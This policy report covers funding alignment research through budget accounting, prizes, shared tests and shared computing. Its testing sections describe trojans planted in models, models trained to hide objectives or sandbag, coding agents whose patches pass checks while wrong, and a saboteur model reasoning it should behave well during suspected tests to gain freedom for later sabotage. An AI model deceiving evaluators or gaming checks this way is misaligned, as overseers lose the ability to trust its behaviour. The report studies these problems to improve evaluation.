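An agency could also reduce its obligation by labeling less of its research as AI. For example, 5% of NSF's fiscal 2026 AI request would be $21 million if only the AI area counted, and $26 million if AI work under other headings counted too. A fixed dollar amount would avoid this problem and let Congress start with a sum that the field could use well. There are few experienced alignment researchers, so an agency that must spend $141 million within a year may fund weak proposals.

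The National Research Council's warning about putting all computing research in one initiative also applies to alignment research. If all interpretability grants were labeled as alignment, an administration that disliked the subject could easily find and cancel them. Agencies should therefore be able to report a grant under alignment while paying for it from a general computing program.

### How spending can double without any new research

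The invented example below has three projects, whose budgets and activities are the same in both years. The agencies classify one of them as alignment research in the first year and all three in the second.

| Project | Spending each year | Reported as alignment, year 1 | Reported as alignment, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University grants on interpretability | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
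| Drone vision that resists camouflage | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Software that explains medical scans to doctors | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Total | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million |

Reported spending has doubled, but the agencies have funded no new research. The change in a reported total equals new spending, minus spending that has ended, plus the net amount of existing spending that agencies have moved under the heading. Here the change is 0 − 0 + 20 = $20 million. If the agencies had also canceled $5 million of the interpretability grants, the total would still have risen by 75%.

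The reported budget of the high-performance computing program also grew in its early years partly because the program began to count existing work. The budget rose 25%, from $750 million in fiscal 1993 to an estimated $938 million in 1994. But the 1994 total included $42 million for the National Security Agency, which joined the program that year. The agency had spent $44 million on related work the year before, when the program did not count it. Without the agency, the budget rose by about 19%, and even that figure includes other projects that agencies had moved into the program.

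Relabeling can be honest, because the first year's total may have left out relevant work that nobody had thought to include. In this example, however, the two added projects are poor candidates for relabeling. The drone research could count as adversarial robustness, but it is about recognizing objects. The medical software may help doctors without showing whether its explanations are true, which was also a weakness of DARPA's Explainable AI program.

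The following rules would make relabeling much harder to mistake for growth:

- Agencies should count a project in full only if its main purpose is to find out whether AI systems pursue what people intend, or to make them do so. For a mixed project, they should count only work with its own budget and staff.
- The supplement should list every unclassified project, with the amount and a short description.
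- When the definition changes or an agency joins, the agencies should recalculate the previous year's total in the same way. In the example, the first year's total would become $40 million, and the growth would be zero.
- New awards, relabeled projects and projects that have ended should appear in separate columns.
- Outside researchers should check a sample every year. The sample should include some AI projects that agencies left out, so that the check can find undercounting too.

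Congress could require all this in the law that governs the yearly report, or OSTP and OMB could ask for it in their instructions to agencies. NSF and NIH already publish descriptions of their grants, so this would add little work for them. Defense agencies would find it harder because some of their projects are sensitive. They could report the total for those projects on a separate line, so that readers would know which figure they could not check.

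The table should also come out with the budget request, even if some figures are preliminary. If OMB and the appropriations subcommittees had a list of alignment projects in the spring, they could compare it with the problems that companies were not working on and change the request. A more accurate list a year later would probably come too late to affect that request.

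## Grand challenges, prizes and shared tests

The term "grand challenge" covers several ways of directing researchers to a hard problem. A funder may publish a list of problems it considers important, or offer a prize to whoever meets a set goal. It may also run a shared test, usually once a year, in which every team does the same task on the same data and gets a score. The lists of the 1990s changed federal spending only a little, while prizes and shared tests helped transform driverless vehicles, speech recognition and web search. Alignment researchers have begun to use shared tests too, but they mostly have to plant the flaws they test for, because nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden goals.

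### The computational grand challenges of the 1990s

When Congress passed the High-Performance Computing Act in 1991, the White House science office published a plan called *Grand Challenges*. Figliola describes it as a research strategy and a framework for the agencies' joint program. The plan listed problems too big for the computers of the day, such as forecasting severe weather, predicting new superconductors and simulating air pollution. Like the program as a whole, the plan had no budget of its own.

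The list led to some new projects, in which NSF and DARPA funded teams of computer scientists and physicists, chemists or biologists who might not have worked together otherwise. But many of the problems were listed because agencies were already studying them, so the list mainly relabeled existing projects, as the wider program often did.

Naming a problem also did little to make it solvable. One of the new teams set out in 1993 to simulate two black holes orbiting each other and colliding. Five years later its software still could not follow a pair through a full orbit. In 2005 the physicist Frans Pretorius succeeded with a different form of Einstein's equations. The earlier team had trained people and learned which approaches failed, so it may have brought the solution closer. AI Forge has published similar "research challenges", which are questions for applicants rather than prizes.

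### The vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

Fifteen years after canceling the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed the Mojave Desert fastest within ten hours.

| Race | Course | Entrants | Finishers | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 106 teams applied, 15 reached the final | None | $1 million, not awarded |
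| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 195 applied, 23 reached the final | 5 | $2 million |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 89 applied, 11 reached the final | 6 | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In DARPA's 2004 race, the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about 7 miles. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team in the next race, recalls in *DARPA’s Impact on AI* that no robot lasted 30 minutes. DARPA doubled the prize for the 2005 race, which Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Stanley's laser scanners found smooth ground close to the car, and its software learned what that ground looked like on camera so it could recognize similar ground farther ahead. In 2007 the vehicles also had to obey traffic laws and share the road with other cars. Carnegie Mellon came first and Stanford second.

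Better computers, laser scanners and satellite navigation account for some of the improvement since the 1980s, but the rules also helped. Martin Marietta had practiced on its demonstration road hundreds of times, whereas DARPA gave the desert racers their route only two hours before the start. Teams could not tune their software to one stretch of road, so they had to build vehicles that could handle unfamiliar roads.

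Google cofounder Larry Page was in the crowd in 2005, and a few years later he persuaded Thrun to start the company's car project, now called Waymo. DARPA's races clearly helped Google find the people it hired, since most of the early team had competed in them. Thrun's claim that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA is probably too strong, since researchers at Carnegie Mellon and in Germany had cars steering themselves on highways in the 1990s.

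The full cost of DARPA's races was much higher than the $5.5 million it paid out in prizes, because DARPA also had to run the events and dozens of losing teams spent their own or their sponsors' money. Before the 2007 race, DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles, so by then it was combining a prize with ordinary research funding.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The prizes totaled $29.5 million (DARPA, 2024). The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as those that read PDF files or transfer data over the Internet. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so the AI models could not have seen the answers in training. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned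 more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the rest of the program working.

Seven of the 42 teams in the semifinal reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws in the final, then corrected the number to 63. The systems together found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

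The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the competition's own database, counted 25. After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. They had found 83 when the offer ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is good evidence that the skills the prize rewarded were useful outside the competition.

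DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. The cost per flaw was higher, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle of these as a separate task, and several teams often found the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. This excludes salaries and prizes.

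Reliability largely decided the ranking. Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, a standard technique that runs a program on many altered inputs to trigger failures. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three. The systems that came second and third both stopped working long before the end. DARPA wanted tools that people could use, so rewarding reliability made sense, but a funder looking for new ideas could easily give such a prize to the wrong team.

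The study also found that automatic checks let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents repair the planted flaws and then reviewed the results by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. Most of the finalists' systems made such mistakes less often, but none of the checks could rule them out.

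### How shared tests changed speech and language research

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that speech recognition researchers were building systems without gaining any sure knowledge. Each laboratory demonstrated its own system on its own recordings, so nobody could tell which methods were better. Pierce had also chaired a committee whose 1966 report led the government to cut most of its funding for machine translation.

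DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, and its program manager Charles Wayne required the teams he funded to take a common test. The standards agency now called NIST gave every team the same recordings and transcripts to develop its system with. On a set date, it sent out new recordings without transcripts. The teams returned their systems' output, NIST scored it all the same way, and the teams met to explain what they had done.

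The usual score was the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the system replaced with a different word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "show me every ship in port" and the system writes "show every sheep in the port", it has replaced one word, left out one and added one. That is three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50%.

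Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a problem in statistics, whereas many researchers had tried to write down what experts knew about sounds and grammar. For a sound A, the group's system looked for the words W with the highest value of P(A|W) × P(W). P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, and P(A|W) is the probability that saying them would produce that sound. The researchers could estimate both from data, without rules written by experts.

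Statistical systems, including the one Carnegie Mellon built in 1987, did well on DARPA's tests, and teams with worse scores soon adopted their methods. This was easy because the winners had to explain at the meetings how their systems worked. DARPA and NIST ran similar tests on answering questions about air travel and extracting facts from news reports. Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky later traced which subjects authors in computational linguistics worked on between 1980 and 2008. They found that the government's tests brought new people into the field and helped connect its older topics with statistical methods.

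The tests were one of several causes of the move to statistical methods. IBM's group had adopted statistics in the 1970s, and computers and digital text were becoming much cheaper. But with shared tests, a laboratory that preferred grammatical rules could no longer dismiss its rivals by pointing to its own demonstration.

Shared tests can also make a field too cautious. "Towards increasing speech recognition error rates", a 1996 paper by Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, argued that a really new method would probably score worse at first, so researchers who had to lower the error rate every year would keep adjusting the old one. Neural networks, which all three had worked on, did not become the leading method until after 2010.

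### The value of the TREC search tests

In 1992 NIST began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search software that DARPA helped to fund. NIST gave participating teams a collection of documents and a set of topics to search for. Nobody could read the whole collection to find every relevant document, so NIST pooled the top results from all the systems and paid people to judge only those. If ten systems each returned 100 documents on a topic, the judges had at most 1,000 to read, and usually far fewer because the lists overlapped. Over TREC's first six years, search systems roughly doubled their scores.

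NIST later hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's value. RTI's 2010 report put the benefit at $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar that NIST and its partners had spent. Most of this came from savings for researchers, who no longer had to build their own test collections. RTI also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which it thought might have saved users up to 3 billion hours.

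The estimate of researchers' savings depends on what they reported in a survey, but it is much more reliable than the claim about web search. Search companies had strong reasons of their own to improve, and nobody can observe what they would have done without TREC. Even the lower ratio is a good return for work that no single company had much reason to pay for.

### When a prize or test works

A prize or shared test needs a result that someone can check. Anyone could see whether a car had crossed the desert, and NIST could count the wrong words in a transcript. For alignment, the organizers would need to know whether a model had a hidden goal, which is harder to check.

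A competition also needs enough capable teams that are able to enter. Each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial AI models. DARPA also ran three unscored rounds before the final so that teams and organizers could fix technical faults. Without such help, a prize for work on the largest AI models would mostly attract the companies that make them.

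Finally, the score has to be hard to raise without getting better at the real task. NIST used new recordings for each test, and DARPA kept its desert route secret. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could have flooded the judges with guesses, so the rules deducted points for inaccurate submissions. The penalty was negligible for a team that was right 90% of the time, but was 13% of the score for one that was right 40% of the time. The company Theori lost 16 points to the penalty, which dropped it from second place to third and reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

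### TrojAI's sealed tests

The closest thing in AI safety to a DARPA speech test was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. A trojan is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. For example, a model that reads road signs might work perfectly except when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. TrojAI paid teams to write software that inspects a model and estimates the probability that it has a trojan.

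NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the program and planted trojans in about half of them, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). They published some models for practice and kept the rest secret. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on computers without Internet access, so no team could inspect a secret model and help its detector.

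The main score measured how often a detector would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One of the most successful approaches searched for an input that would trigger the hidden response. A team led by Purdue University used it to score 0.90 or more in most rounds.

Secret models helped expose detectors that were fitted too closely to the published practice models. In one round, the Purdue team's early entries did very well on the published models and badly on the secret ones, and later entries narrowed the gap. NIST also kept a second secret set for the best-performing detectors. In the entries that Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the two secret sets were similar, so the teams were probably not learning the answers by submitting repeatedly. But a detector that did well in one round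 often did poorly on the models from another.

Large language models made the test require much more storage per model. A 2021 round used 2,664 small text classifiers, which took up 35 gigabytes. The first round on large language models, in 2024, used only 24, which took up 305 gigabytes. Just 12 of those were in the secret test, and four teams got perfect scores on them. This was unlikely to be luck, because if six of the 12 had trojans, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score once in 924 tries.

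The perfect scores still overstated how well the detectors worked. NIST had admitted a trojaned model to that round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the four detectors on models with less reliable trojans, the scores fell, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. The drop was much smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, typically less than 0.05. An attacker who gets many chances may be content with a trojan that works half the time, so the original test had left out a realistic threat.

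Purdue's method for language models depended on another feature of the planted trojans, which made a model produce one particular sentence. The software tried each word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checked whether the model then completed the same sentence after many unrelated prompts. This can find a fixed response, but a model with a hidden goal might pursue it in different words every time, and the method would not detect that.

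### Half of the alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a planted hidden goal. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 9 of those 10, along with 9 of the 90 clean models. Half of its 18 flags would be wrong, and it would miss one model with a hidden goal.

The share of flagged models that have the flaw is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of all models with the flaw. TrojAI planted trojans in about half its models. With p at 50%, the same detector would be wrong about only 10% of the models it flagged. If one model in 100 had a hidden goal, it would be wrong about 92% of the models it flagged. TrojAI's ranking score would be the same in all these cases, so a buyer could not tell from the score what share of the alarms were correct.

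An inspector could run a second test on the 18 flagged models. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would clear about 8 of the 9 clean models and still flag about 8 of the 9 with planted trojans. But false alarms often have a common cause. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass. A second detector may well flag the same model for the same reason. The shortcut may also be worth fixing, in which case the alarm was useful even though nobody planted a trojan.

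### Teams search a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether people could find an objective planted in a language model, one more like a goal than a fixed response. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in the software that scores AI models' answers during training. One supposed bias was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it.

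Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. The result is encouraging for inspectors inside an AI company, but less so for outsiders, who can rarely search a commercial model's training data for suspicious documents.

The experiment was also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer cannot take the test again. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two questioning techniques that had sometimes worked on the original revealed almost nothing on the copy. One of them made the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but did not test whether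 it would have led an auditor to the objective.

Later experiments had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models.

Anthropic had more success with a blind test of its own audit, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected incriminating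 behavior by the other two in individual conversations, but this information was lost when it combined the results of thousands of conversations. The test was easy because the saboteurs made no effort to hide, but an audit that relied only on automatic scores would still have failed it.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A method that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones, though all these tests assume it will. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of extra training on one subject, which can leave a clear trace inside the model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to separate from the model's normal abilities.

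The best evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a shared test of 56 models. The researchers chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each one in four models, using two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the planted behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

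The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent succeeded an average of 51% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22% of the time on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. Some tools that helped with the easier models made the agent do worse on the harder ones. A laboratory that tested its tools only on the easier models could have concluded that they were ready for use.

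Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool found internal features related to programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the model was doing. A test that scored only the tool's output might have counted this case as a success.

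Selection can make planted flaws look even easier to find. Researchers normally check that a planted behavior is strong before using the model in a test, as NIST did with its 95% rule. Nobody filters natural flaws this way. Organizers can reduce the problem by including weak flaws and using several methods to plant them. They could also add models with natural flaws that developers discovered after release, though the collection will lack the hardest flaws to find because nobody has found them yet.

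### Models that recognize tests

A current language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a speech recognizer of 1990 made the same errors whether or not NIST was scoring it. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from those in real use. The best model they tried scored 0.83 on the scale TrojAI used, compared with 0.92 for people.

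Researchers in that experiment asked the models to make the distinction, but did not show that the models act on it. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues gives a more worrying example from 2026. In one conversation, an employee told a saboteur model to release another AI system without permission. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the request might be a test, and that if so, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for "actual sabotage" later. It then refused, so a test that scored only the final answer would have recorded good behavior.

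Researchers had trained this model to do harm, so the example cannot show how often ordinary models reason this way. But the problem also occurs outside such experiments. The International AI Safety Report published in February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Even a model that usually behaves well can get a misleading score. Suppose it does something harmful in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of harm will be 1%. If the next version recognizes 96% of test tasks, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, and the model will look five times safer although its behavior in real use has not changed. To correct the figure, a tester would need to know how often the model recognized the test, and the model's written reasoning may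 not include everything that affects its answer.

More realistic tests would help, such as ones built from records of real work. Another option is to examine a model without running it, so that it has no test to recognize. Some TrojAI detectors did this by looking for statistical anomalies in the model's weights, but these methods became much less effective as models grew. In AuditBench, tools that looked at a model's internal activity did worse on average than the best ways of questioning it. Interpretability may eventually solve test recognition, but a funder cannot yet rely on it.

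### Prizes for alignment and interpretability

Prizes in alignment have so far been small and have rarely had a clear criterion for success. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, even when people cannot check its answer. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The judges looked for a situation in which each proposal would fail, and rewarded proposals that forced them to think of a new one. Nobody solved the problem. The contest was a cheap way to find promising people and collect ideas, but its results depended on a few experts' ability to think of counterexamples.

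A 2024 interpretability competition organized by Stephen Casper and colleagues had a more objective test. Entrants tried to help ordinary people work out which triggers the organizers had planted in an image classifier. The winning methods beat the previous record, but people still could not identify the triggers reliably. Reese and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in TrojAI, where researchers tried to turn triggers into pictures with captions. The caption for a fork trigger mentioned a fork on a plate, but the caption for an elephant-skin trigger described a plate of food with a banana.

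Larger prizes are beginning to appear. In late 2025 the AI company Martian announced $1 million in prizes for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. More money will attract more entrants, but it also makes a weak scoring rule more harmful. If judges reward explanations that merely sound convincing, they may repeat the main weakness of DARPA's Explainable AI program.

Instead of planting flaws, organizers could use the extra exam from the Heilmeier example, in which teams use their explanations to predict how changes inside an ordinary model will alter its behavior. Organizers would have to stop teams from making the changes on their own copy of the model and reporting the results. One way would be to give the written explanations to people without access to the model and have them make the predictions.

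## Shared computers, chip fabrication and networks

A government can pay for equipment that many researchers share, instead of choosing projects or running a test. This makes one kind of work much cheaper, so more people do it. Officials still steer the research by deciding what the equipment can do and who may use it, but they do not have to guess which idea will succeed. DARPA's chip service and NSF's national network worked this way in the 1980s. Alignment researchers outside the AI companies now need something similar, since few can afford to run the largest models and none can freely examine the ones that companies keep private.

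### MOSIS: many chip designs on one wafer

Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, using a set of stencils called masks to define each layer of the circuit. The masks cost about the same whether the wafer carries one design or fifty, so a professor who wanted a few copies of an experimental chip had to pay for nearly a whole production run.

In the late 1970s Carver Mead at Caltech and Lynn Conway, then at Xerox, worked out simple design rules that students could learn in one course. Conway (1981), in *The MPC Adventures*, describes how students at several universities then shared production runs. DARPA paid the University of Southern California to turn the idea into a regular service, MOSIS, which opened in January 1981. Cohen and Lewicki (1981), in *MOSIS*, explain the process they had built there:

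1. A designer emailed MOSIS a file describing the shapes on each layer of the chip, usually over the ARPANET.
2. Software checked the file and packed the design with others onto dies, the small rectangles that become separate chips. One early run fitted 65 designs onto 18 kinds of die.
3. One company made the masks, and another used them to make the wafers.
4. MOSIS staff tested sample circuits on every die, cut up the wafers, packaged the chips and sent them to the designers.

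Some copies of any chip are faulty, so MOSIS aimed to make enough copies of each design to give the designer a better than 90% chance of getting at least two good ones. If half of all copies worked, seven would be enough, because the chance of fewer than two good ones would be (1 + 7) / 2^7, or about 6%.

Sharing greatly reduced the cost. A $50,000 run split among 65 designs, for example, would cost about $770 per design. According to MOSIS 2.0, the service's present-day successor, a design often cost only a few hundred dollars and the chips came back in six to eight weeks. DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service* gives a range of four to 10 weeks.

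MOSIS asked manufacturers to accept its design rules so that it could switch manufacturers without making designers start again. The rules also influenced what researchers worked on. In 1981 MOSIS offered only one type of manufacturing process, so anyone whose design needed two layers of metal had to wait or go elsewhere.

Its best-known users were David Patterson's group at Berkeley and John Hennessy's at Stanford, which were both designing processors. Many commercial processors of the time had long lists of complicated instructions. The two groups thought that a processor with a few simple instructions could run programs faster. Patterson's students designed much of the first Berkeley chip, RISC I, in graduate classes. They sent the design off for fabrication in June 1981, but repeated problems with the masks delayed working chips until May 1982, much longer than the usual turnaround. Sun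 Microsystems later based its SPARC processors on the Berkeley work, and Hennessy helped found a company to sell the Stanford design, MIPS.

IBM researchers had begun a similar design in the 1970s, so the idea would probably have reached the market without MOSIS. But IBM published little about it at first, while the universities could use working chips to argue for it publicly. DARPA also gave both university groups research contracts, so cheap fabrication was only part of its contribution.

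MOSIS fabricated 1,706 chip designs in the year to June 1985, when DARPA and NSF began a joint program to pay for student chips. By June 1990 more than 140 universities could use it for teaching, and over 5,500 students were taking chip design classes, according to an NSF award summary on Grantome. USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) reports that the government stopped paying for student chips in 1996, but MOSIS continued to make them for free. Staff spent one to two weeks per fabrication run answering students' questions. By 2005 MOSIS had fabricated more than 50,000 designs.

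### NSF's supercomputer centers and NSFNET

In the early 1980s, few American university researchers could use a supercomputer unless they worked with a weapons laboratory or traveled abroad. NSF set up five national centers in 1985 and 1986, at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. Committees of scientists still had to choose which projects got computer time, but applicants asked for hours on a machine instead of a whole research budget. The Princeton center closed within five years, after the maker of its supercomputer went out of business.

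Most researchers worked far from a center, so NSF built a network, NSFNET. It opened in 1986 and linked the five centers and a national laboratory for atmospheric research. By mid-1987 it was overloaded, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. That November NSF chose Merit, a network run by Michigan universities, to build a faster network with IBM, the telephone company MCI and the state of Michigan. The new network was running eight months later.

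| Date | Link speed (bits per second) | Time to send a 10-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 56,000 | 24 minutes |
| July 1988 | 1.5 million | 52 seconds |
| Late 1992 | 45 million | 2 seconds |

Federal agencies' networks then used several incompatible protocols (rules for exchanging data). In 1985 Dennis Jennings, who ran NSF's networking program, decided that NSFNET would use only TCP/IP, the protocols DARPA had developed for connecting different networks. Some scientists preferred the system their own computers already used, and many governments expected a rival international standard to replace TCP/IP. Jennings's choice let any campus join, whatever computers it owned. NSF also required universities that took its money for a connection to open that connection to all qualified users on campus, not only supercomputer users.

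NSF paid for the national backbone and helped regional networks connect campuses to it. NSF's acceptable use policy limited the backbone to research and education, so a company's scientists could use it to work with a university, but the company could not use it to sell products. Businesses that wanted to sell products online had to pay private networks, which gave those networks a market.

In 1991, a company set up by NSFNET's operators began selling commercial access over NSFNET's lines. Competitors complained that IBM and MCI were profiting from a public project, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on NSFNET's management in 1992. That year Congress let NSF carry more commercial traffic.

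NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone on April 30, 1995. NSF had helped set up exchange points where private networks could pass traffic to one another, and it gave the regional networks a shrinking subsidy to buy service from the private ones. It had spent about $200 million on the whole program. Commercial networks would probably have grown anyway, but NSFNET gave them a large group of users who already shared one set of protocols.

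The handover worked because companies wanted to sell Internet access. MOSIS could also charge commercial customers. It still operates, and All About Circuits describes its recent agreement with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. A facility for examining AI models may never have many paying customers, so its funder should not assume that a company will take it over.

### What outside alignment researchers lack

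Researchers outside the AI companies can run small models on their own machines, but large ones need far more memory. Each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually takes up two bytes. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters therefore requires about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips called GPUs, spread over several machines.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers studied. About 61% of the papers published since February 2023 used models that scored under 40% on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86%. Small models have since improved a lot, so the scores would be higher now, but the gap in size between the models studied and the leading ones remains. Many of these researchers had access to better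 open models, which suggests that the difficulty of running them was part of the problem.

Outside researchers also usually lack access to the internals of leading commercial models, and more computing power does not help if a model's owner forbids that access. They can pay to send questions to a model, but the company normally returns only the answers. Interpretability research requires reading the model's internal activity and often changing it, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed the rhyme "rabbit".

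Universities also have few engineers who can spread a large model over many GPUs and keep it running. A student may spend months on this before testing an idea. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) received NSF money in 2025 to assign a staff AI specialist to each of 30 projects on one of its machines. Computing time is much less useful to a research group without this kind of help.

### The National AI Research Resource

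The government's main response to the shortage of computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. NSF started a much smaller two-year pilot in January 2024, mostly using contributions from companies and computers that agencies already owned.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot* that the pilot's machines together equaled about 5,000 H100s, then the leading AI chip. Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 by the end of 2024. One aging supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's total and was due to close in October 2024, which would leave the equivalent of about 625 H100s. The computing time allocated to AI projects by mid-2024 came to roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4, and NSF had to divide it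 among many projects.

Companies also contributed. Nvidia promised $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits, according to NSF. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered 10 researchers access to Claude, but for work on climate change.

Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF had counted 6,000 students by early 2026. Requests for computing time take about three pages, and reviewers consider them every month, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

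In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award of $35 million over five years pays for a common website, user support and coordination among the owners of the computers. According to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it cannot pay for research or new machines. NAIRR's capacity therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute.

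NSF had already announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI hubs in August. State governments, universities, companies and donors will work together to give researchers computing power and train technical staff. NSF describes the hubs as serving science across disciplines, so they may help alignment researchers, but only alongside researchers in other fields.

For comparison, the NSF office that funds most of the agency's shared computing spent $249 million in fiscal 2025, according to NSF (2026). That figure excludes a large new supercomputer in Texas, which has its own budget.

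### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine large open models, whose parameters anyone can download, without running them on their own machines. NSF announced a $9 million grant for it in 2024. The award runs until April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*.

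An ordinary supercomputer center lends a researcher machines, and the researcher has to load a model onto them. NDIF keeps models loaded and lets many people use the same copy. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which of the model's internal values to record or change. Free software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Any changes affect only that experiment, not the shared model.

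Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a program, only a few lines long, that changes how a model completes the phrase "The truth is the". The program raises the activity of three of the model's neurons to a fixed value, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". In speed tests, a standard experiment ran faster through NDIF than on the researchers' own reserved machines when the model had at least about 3 billion parameters. NDIF also saved the time needed to load the model.

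NDIF is free for researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and its online forum has over 1,200 members. These figures overstate use of the facility itself, because anyone can run NNsight on their own computers.

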